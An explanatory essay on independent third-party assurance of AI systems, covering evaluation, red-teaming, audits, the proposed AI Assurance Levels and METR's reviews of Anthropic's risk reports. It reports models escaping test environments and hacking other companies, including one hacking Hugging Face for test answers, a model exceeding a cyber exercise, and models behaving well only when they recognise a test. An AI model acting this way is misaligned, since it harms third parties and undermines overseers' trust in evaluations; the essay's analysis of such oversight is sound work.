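# Independent technical bodies between AI developers and users: how outside assurance works

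## What AI assurance is and who provides it

A company that develops an AI system knows far more about it than its users do. Its staff chose the training data, ran the internal tests and read the reports of what went wrong, and the company keeps most of this confidential. It also earns more when customers and investors believe the system is safe. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt the company's claims, even the true ones, and usually cannot tell which are true.

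The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Assessors compare a system, or the company behind it, with stated expectations of safety and reliability. Communication is part of the definition because a test result gives outsiders no assurance unless it is shared with them.

Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. In January 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the leading companies published results of their own safety tests, and that consumers, businesses and governments had to trust them.

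### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and certification

People in the field use these terms loosely, and a single example helps distinguish them. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that takes a user's symptoms and suggests possible causes and whether to see a doctor.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the chatbot a thousand written cases, with answers doctors agreed on beforehand, and count how often it tells someone with the signs of a heart attack to rest at home. Strictly, the result applies only to cases like the ones tested.

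Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find weaknesses before others do. A tester might claim to be a nurse and ask for the largest safe dose of a sedative, or mention a pregnancy early in a long conversation and check whether the chatbot still takes it into account forty messages later. One dangerous answer proves a weakness, but finding none proves much less, since the next tester may be more inventive. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who had worked at the US AI Safety Institute, sharply criticized the practice, saying that each company makes up its own procedure, calls it red-teaming and puts it on its website.

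An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, usually with non-public information. Suppose the chatbot's maker promises that a doctor reviews every conversation about chest pain within a day. Using the chatbot can't confirm this, so an auditor would ask for the review logs, check a sample and interview the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls checking one specific claim "verification", and proposes audits of frontier developers that combine it with a broader evaluation of the company's systems and practices. It also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence such an audit can give.

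The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Someone must write those requirements first. A certifier could attest that the chatbot meets a published standard for recognising emergencies, but the certificate would not cover the quality of its other advice. In accreditation, a national body checks that the certifiers themselves are competent and impartial.

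The chatbot could do well on one of these checks and badly on another. It might score 98 per cent on the thousand cases, but a determined red-teamer might get past its safeguards in an afternoon, and the company's logs might contain no doctor's review of a conversation since spring.

### Who does the checking

The same test carries different weight depending on who runs it. ISO's drafting rules distinguish a first party (the manufacturer or supplier), a second party (the user or purchaser) and a third party (an independent body). The check is first-party if the chatbot's developer runs the thousand cases, second-party if a hospital runs them before buying, and third-party if an independent laboratory runs them.

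Developers know the most about their systems, but they are the least credible judges of them. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why developers' checks on their own work fall short. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and may not foresee how a product will hurt people unlike themselves, and commercial deadlines put pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Buyers have better motives for checking. techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, points out that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, which makes procurement an important point of control. But a hospital seldom employs people who can test a frontier model, and a patient using the chatbot at home has no procurement staff to vet it.

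That leaves third-party assessors, people or bodies outside the developer that test its systems or check its claims. A contractor is an outsider only in name if it runs tests the developer designed and the developer can decide what to publish. Readers should probably treat the results of such tests as close to first-party evidence.

Universities are the oldest of these bodies. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, among others, study AI systems and publish on how to assess them. *From Campus to Community Part 3*, from the Linux Foundation, argues that universities can follow a deployed system for years, which is hard to fit into a corporate research budget, and that their neutrality makes their findings credible. But Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that academic institutions lack the resources to keep pace with large technology firms or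 even many startups.

Non-profit evaluators specialise in testing frontier models. METR and Apollo Research have both run pilots with developers that gave them more access than the public has. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Such groups have rare skills and study questions that few others do, but they cannot require developers to give them access.

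Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Reich's institute. They can bring official standing to tests of risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they struggle to match private salaries. Congress never authorised or funded the American institute, so, according to Reich, the Commerce Department initially paid for it with the little money it could spare.

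Commercial auditors and testing firms can grow with demand, as other kinds of auditor have. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. These firms cannot yet show buyers that their work is good. The government describes the quality of the assurance on sale as unclear, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

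Standards bodies such as ISO write the requirements that others test against, but they do not necessarily check anyone themselves. ISO does not provide certification and sends companies to outside certifiers. BSI both writes standards and checks against them, and its testing service uses an ISO standard on measuring bias.

### The safety filter as a gate and as a source of information

People often picture all these bodies as a safety filter between developer and user. (The software that screens a chatbot's output is also called a safety filter, but that is a different thing.) This picture leaves unclear what happens when the filter catches something.

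On one reading, the filter is a gate, and a product that fails stays off the market. Medicines are regulated this way. The United States began requiring approval before sale after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In the European Union, an accredited body must review the design of some high-risk products and run tests to support the manufacturer's declaration that they comply with the law. A medical chatbot subject to such a gate could not launch until it passed.

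On the other reading, the filter supplies information and others decide what to do with it. The assessor reports that the chatbot misses one heart attack in fifty. The developer may fix the chatbot, the hospital may decline to buy it, a legislator may propose a rule, or nothing may happen.

Most AI assessors today are of the second kind. Reich said explicitly that the US institute made no rules and existed to inform the policymakers who might. Its staff were "always at pains" to say that it was not a safety certification agency. In September 2026 Curi still described the American process as voluntary. Developers can still choose to change a product because of what assessors find. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers addressed them.

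This may change. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. One inspiration was a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled on the organisation through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Such a body could block a deployment only if its members agreed to abide by a bad result. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, but a law can require a company to hire an auditor and still leave the launch decision with the company.

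### The case for outside checks

The usual argument for outside assurance is an analogy with industries where independent testing is long established. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the audit think tank AVERI, gave Kahn the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. The certification mark of Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year. Manufacturers will pay for such tests even when the law does not require them if shoppers avoid untested goods. But Brundage and colleagues concede that getting every manufacturer to take part has often required regulation.

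Aviation shows the risk of letting a company certify its own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

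Financial audit is the closest parallel to AI assurance because it deals with confidential information. An accountant reads a company's books and publishes an opinion that investors can use, without disclosing the books. AI developers also have good reason to keep some information private, so publishing everything can't realistically replace review by someone trustworthy.

As their advocates mostly acknowledge, these precedents include failures of outside checks too. The 737 MAX had an outside regulator, and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The cases are therefore evidence against outside checks that have lost their independence as much as against self-certification, and who pays the assessor is a large part of that problem. The comparison with AI is also limited because batteries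 and airframes rest on long-established engineering, while the science of testing frontier AI is young.

More direct evidence came in the summer of 2026. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that, some months before, a contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models had hacked three other companies. Nobody had detected this at the time. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public knows only because the companies chose to disclose the incidents, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

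That is convincing for Anthropic's case and a little less so for OpenAI's, where Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It is also unclear whether an auditor would have found what Anthropic missed for months even though it had all its records. But an auditor with a right to publish could at least have reported whatever it found.

The advocates have interests of their own. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that helps to fund AVERI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* was co-written by staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might do the auditing. Much of the case for outside audits comes from a fairly small circle, though none of this makes the argument wrong.

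### The case against relying on them

Outside checks cost money and take time, and while they remain voluntary, only careful companies pay for them. The UK government cites a 2021 survey which found that certifying a cybersecurity product took six months to a year on average, and that many firms skipped certification because of the price. AI developers change their systems much faster than that. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so a slow assessor risks certifying a version that has already been replaced. In practice, though, assessors have had too little time, rarely more than a few weeks and sometimes only days.

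Outside assessment also creates a risk of leaks, because each assessor who sees a model's inner workings or the details of its safeguards is another person a competitor or criminal could get them from. The UK government found that firms may withhold information for this reason, particularly when nobody has told them what an assessor needs. Financial auditors and security testers handle comparable secrets under strict terms, which suggests that the problem is manageable. But the contractor's mistake in the Anthropic incidents shows that testing itself can do damage, and using more outside testers creates more chances for such mistakes.

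False reassurance seems the most serious objection. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes, that a clean audit rules out fraud, and the reasonable assurance that the auditor has promised. Reich worried that people would take the US institute's narrow tests as proof that the whole model was safe. A hospital could make the same error with the medical chatbot if it took a certificate for the protection of patient data as evidence that the chatbot's advice was sound. Some of the tools are also doubtful. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

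Cotra (2026) takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra supports outside evaluation but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and when a model does well on a published test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to pass. The medical chatbot is an easier case, because doctors can agree on what it should have told the man with chest pain. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, so an auditor who signs off on it is mostly offering a judgement.

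## How an outside assessment is carried out

An assessor typically agrees the scope and terms with the company, gathers evidence, runs tests, weighs the results, lets the company correct factual errors, publishes its findings, and then states when its conclusion expires. Frontier AI has no standard procedure yet, so the steps and their order vary. Some assessors run no tests of their own, and some revise a finished review when the company changes the document under review.

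### Agreeing scope and terms

An assessment starts from a claim or a question. Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot says that it reliably sends people with heart attacks to hospital. The assessor and the maker first have to agree on what "reliably" means, which version the assessor will examine, which documents it may read, and whether the maker can cut parts of the report or block its publication. They should put this agreement in writing and let readers see it.

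Brundage and colleagues report that developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's work. If the terms stay secret, a reader can't tell whether the assessor looked for a problem and found none or wasn't allowed to look.

The parties also need to agree on what the assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three functions in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

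In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It can rerun the developer's tests to see whether the results hold up (replication). It can also check whether the tests measure what they should (methodology review), since a hacking exercise, for example, may mostly reward skill at puzzles. Or it can follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release (holistic review). However, an assessor who only reruns a badly designed test will reproduce its flaws, and one who only reads the design will miss errors that appear when the test is run. A holistic reviewer can find a weak inference but depends on the developer's documents for the facts.

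For robustness, the assessor uses its own methods instead of the developer's tests, and these may include attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This works better for finding problems that the developer never thought to look for. But assessors design their studies differently, so their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

Supplementation means the developer brings in outside help, such as a specialist in pathogens or extra testers during a busy period. The Forum says the purpose is more to add expertise or capacity than to evaluate safety claims. Supplementation may well improve the developer's testing, but it does not count as an outside check. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and its report largely leaves the timing and depth of outside work to them.

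### How much confidence an audit can give

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. From the second level up, auditors also check the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still assumes | What the auditor can conclude |
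|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, by querying several versions of it, plus some internal documents and interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | Standard tests revealed no dangerous capability of a given kind |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, including some of their internals, with safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | The sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules |
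| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this and the hardware, through several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat |

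If a developer promises that a doctor reviews every conversation about chest pain within a day, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and largely accept the developer's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the logs and interview some of the doctors. At AAL-3, the auditor would see all the logs as they came in. An AAL-4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the logging system.

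In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, though they called these figures very uncertain.

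Those top levels are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor must establish that nothing is missing. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor must account for the company's use of computing power, which is technically hard, and needs cryptographic records of how each model was produced. AAL-4 also requires chips that can prove what they have been running, and inspectors who take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Some of the tools exist only as prototypes. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software that lets an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

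The institutions needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also missing. AAL-3 requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit and an oversight body that can inspect it. AAL-4 probably needs a government, since its proposed uses include checking a safety agreement between the United States and China. The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only if significant investment began soon.

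### Why audit the whole company

An accurate finding about one model can still mislead people about the company that made the model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for treating the company, not the model, as the most important unit of an audit.

An audit's findings may not apply to every way a model is used. An auditor might test the public chatbot while a hospital uses a custom version with fewer guardrails. The maker might relax a filter or connect a new search tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm inside software that has it carry out many steps in a row. If thieves can copy the model from the company's training servers, they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

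Anthropic disclosed a problem of this kind in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats took place over eleven months. An evaluator who tested the public product with its filters on could not have detected the problem, but an auditor who asked for a list of everywhere the company ran its models, and the safeguards covering each place, might have caught it.

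Besides costing money, a company-wide audit requires the auditor to combine test scores, interviews and security records into one judgement, and nobody has a standard method for doing that. Brundage and colleagues call for research on such a method. Until one exists, conclusions about companies will probably be vaguer than conclusions about models, though they come closer to what the public wants to know.

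### Gathering evidence

Once the terms are agreed, the assessor asks for documents, records and people to interview. It should end up with a body of evidence and a list of what it requested but did not get. The depth of access varies widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other internal material, and staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits.

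The usual weakness at this stage is that the company decides what material the assessor receives. It may choose flattering material, but it may also not know everything it has. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins by its models, but the search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

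The outside assessment helped before METR had read those files, because somebody at Anthropic had to put them together. This case also shows how little an assessor could have done with the original set, which had looked complete to Anthropic.

An assessor can partly protect itself by drawing its own random sample of the logs and comparing public documents with private ones. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the company, which is established practice in financial auditing.

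### Running tests

Assessors with access to a model test it and record the results as counts and transcripts. When they replicate a developer's tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Small errors matter most near a threshold, because a slight rewording of a question can change a model's answer and a biased scoring method can put the result on the wrong side of the threshold. To find such errors, assessors need nearly the same version of the model that the developer tested, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum admits that this is often difficult to arrange.

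Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test also no longer separates capable models from more capable ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, says this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's own testing, that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

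The conditions of a test can matter as much as its questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

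Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. The 21 per cent was also measured under those conditions, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would do the same with its safeguards on.

### What a clean result is worth

Many tests end with no failures at all, and it is easy to make too much of that. Suppose an evaluator runs n trials, the model fails each one with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

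(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 300 trials, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 per cent. A chatbot that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in every twenty attempts, and over a million uses it would give dangerous advice about 10,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

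Even this modest guarantee depends on several assumptions. The trials must be independent. Testing 300 rewordings of one heart-attack case is closer to running one trial than 300. The trials must also resemble real use, so a test made up of clearly written cases will not show how the model responds to a frightened person typing half a sentence. The model and its settings must stay the same after the test, and whoever scores the answers must notice every failure.

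A model that behaves differently when tested breaks the assumption that trials resemble real use. Suppose it recognises a share q of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials show how it ordinarily behaves, so after n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/(n × (1 − q)). If it recognises nine tests in ten, 300 clean trials count as only 30, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, a perfect score puts no limit on how often it fails in use. Running more trials of the same kind helps little, because the evaluator does not know q.

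METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Weighing the evidence

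The assessor next has to decide what its evidence supports, and how strongly. It can reject a company's argument but agree with the conclusion, or reject the argument without claiming that the conclusion is false. METR (2026) did the latter in a review published in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this.

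Honest assessors can also read the same evidence differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

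Cotra, who works at METR, would prefer assessors to work more like scientists at this stage, forming their own hypotheses about a risk and looking for many kinds of evidence on each, instead of marking a company's argument right or wrong. That seems sensible while companies' claims remain so imprecise, but it is slower and less useful to a regulator or customer who wants a yes or no answer.

### Correcting errors and publishing

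The company reads a draft before publication. Assessors sometimes misread logs or misunderstand systems, and the people who built the systems are best placed to notice. But correcting facts can turn into softening the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions.

The company may also revise its document in response to criticism. This is usually good, but the public might then see only the improved document and a favourable review of it. METR dealt with this problem in March 2026 by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later version, which METR received before publication. METR promised to update the review if the published text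 differed in any way that affected its opinions.

Confidential material is usually removed, or redacted, before an assessment is published. For its October assessment of research at Anthropic, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's account of what it contained.

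Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy the methods. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from rapid progress, can join the debate over what counts as safe. Outsiders can also judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that no assessor will publish evidence perfectly. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

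### When a conclusion expires

A finding about an AI system describes a particular version, with particular settings, at a particular time, so assessors should state the conditions under which it holds. Some give dates, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does with its assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Others define the range of models covered. In the 2025 pilot that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope.

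Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would also check things that change faster more often. An auditor might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after each major training run, release or serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor a model's day-to-day behaviour. If the chatbot's maker swapped in a new model, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until somebody reviewed the change.

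Deciding which changes to an AI system require a new review is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but the AI field has not agreed on how large a gain in capability or change to a filter should trigger a review. A strict rule would keep auditors busy with trivial updates, while a loose one would leave certificates in force for systems that had changed considerably, especially if the changes were gradual.

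### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (unintended goals) in its models was low as of July 2026. The rating had been "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

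Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. It first argued that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. As evidence, it cited its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It also argued that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe, but called this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was both hidden and pervasive.

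The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. In the Forum's terms, it was a holistic review, and it involved less than Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-1, where auditors also run tests. METR took on the work before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and altered no conclusions.

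METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put little weight on Anthropic's arguments about its safeguards and the training meant to align the models.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The second point is more damaging, because if Anthropic would probably have written much the same report about more dangerous models, the report is weak evidence that these ones were safe. METR also saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

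A finding that depends on models having limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. METR published the review on 20 October, 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Those capabilities differ from the ability to act covertly, but it would be surprising if they improved quickly and that ability did not improve at all.

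## What expertise assessors need

For their October review, METR's staff had to judge how well Anthropic's models could act covertly and how much to trust monitoring they had not tested themselves. These judgments take different skills, and assessing a whole company takes several more. The main ones are test design and statistics, machine-learning engineering, security, knowledge of the field where the harm might occur, audit practice, and an understanding of law and organisations.

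### What goes wrong without each skill

An assessor who is weak in test design may measure the wrong thing. The medical chatbot could do well on multiple-choice exam questions, which include the right answer among the options, and still fail a patient who mentions the important symptom last. Assessors also need statistics to avoid reading too much into a score. Suppose the old version of the chatbot gets 192 of 200 cases right, and the new version gets 194 right on a different set of 200. The gap is one percentage point, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so these results don't support a claim that the chatbot has improved.

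An assessor needs machine-learning engineers, because without them it can mistake a fault in its own testing software for a weakness in the model. In many tests the model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's move from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK's AISI. METR ran the same tasks on both with five models, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old software. The effect was fairly small, but a team using only one set-up would not have known about it. Engineers also catch the opposite error, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

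Assessors need security specialists to prevent mistakes like the one made by the contractor who connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet. Assessors also need them to interpret results, because an attack that works on a simulated network might fail against a real, defended one.

Assessors need domain knowledge most when they write test cases and grade answers. Some people, women especially, have heart attacks with nausea or jaw pain and little chest pain, and a programmer who doesn't know this could write a thousand cases without including those symptoms. In biology, a grader with no laboratory experience may rate fluent nonsense as dangerous, or overlook the practical tip that makes a difficult procedure work. A child-safety tester who looks only for sexual language will miss the early stages of grooming, which may consist mostly of flattery and requests to keep secrets.

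Assessors need auditing experience as well as engineering skill. Given a claim that doctors review every conversation about chest pain, a good engineer without that experience might accept a written policy and a manager's word as proof. An experienced auditor would sample the logs and ask what happened to any conversation without a review.

Legal mistakes can harm the assessor as well as the assessment. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even for a test, so a red-teamer checking an image generator's safeguards could commit an offence. An assessor who knows little about organisations might interview safety staff in front of their manager, hear no complaints and report that there were none. That finding could be badly wrong if the staff feared consequences for raising a concern, as many Boeing employees did.

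### Why few bodies have them all

Most assessors are too small to employ a virologist, a penetration tester and an auditor all year. Large accounting firms have plenty of auditors but few people who can run tests on a frontier model, and AI developers are trying to hire those people too.

Even a specialist body can be short of staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group produces one of its standard measurements. Staff first adapt the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to check suspicious runs, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. In mid-2026 METR had not published figures for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and cited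 its limited capacity as a reason for gaps in its coverage.

Assessors can fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals to attempt its tasks so that it can measure how long they take a human. Organisations can also form a consortium in which, for example, a university supplies biologists and an accounting firm supplies auditors.

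Both arrangements give more people access to the company's secrets and leave gaps between the specialists' work. A security tester might find that thieves could copy a model from the company's servers, while a biologist might find that the model is dangerous once its safeguards are removed. If they file separate reports, the connection between the two findings may go unnoticed. The lead assessor therefore needs to know enough about each field to see how the findings relate and to notice when a subcontractor's work is poor.

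### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

Written procedures can make scarce expertise go further. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a trained assessor full instructions. The team began with five design requirements. An assurance process should examine both how people built a system and what it does. It should cover the system's whole life and everyone involved, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. It should give assessors clear instructions and produce concrete recommendations, and evidence should show that it works in practice.

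The prototype consists of four documents. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, and an interview protocol gives the assessor questions to check whether they did it. The assessor then scores the system against a rubric of good practice, called a maturity matrix, and writes up the results using a report template that borrows from accounting.

The researchers tried the prototype on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and on a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need some flexibility in applying it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

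These results are encouraging, but the test was weak. The framework's designers ran both trials, so the trials can't show that an outside firm would do as well. The experts could only say how usable and effective the framework seemed to them. Both tools also had one defined job, whereas people use a frontier model for thousands. A stronger test would give the same system to two comparable teams, only one of which had the framework, and compare what they found. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

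The paper's definition of "third-party" is also loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could qualify, though it would not under ISO's definition.

### The International Network's guidance

Governments have tried to improve the more basic skill of running a test properly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya.

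Its advice starts with the purpose of the test. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will never miss a heart attack, so an evaluator who counted only missed emergencies would give it a perfect score. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which errors matter, define what the test measures, and state what it leaves out.

The evaluator then looks for a suitable benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The Network recommends reading some of the questions where possible and checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being tested. It also warns of contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the questions or similar ones and so scores higher than it would on new questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk.

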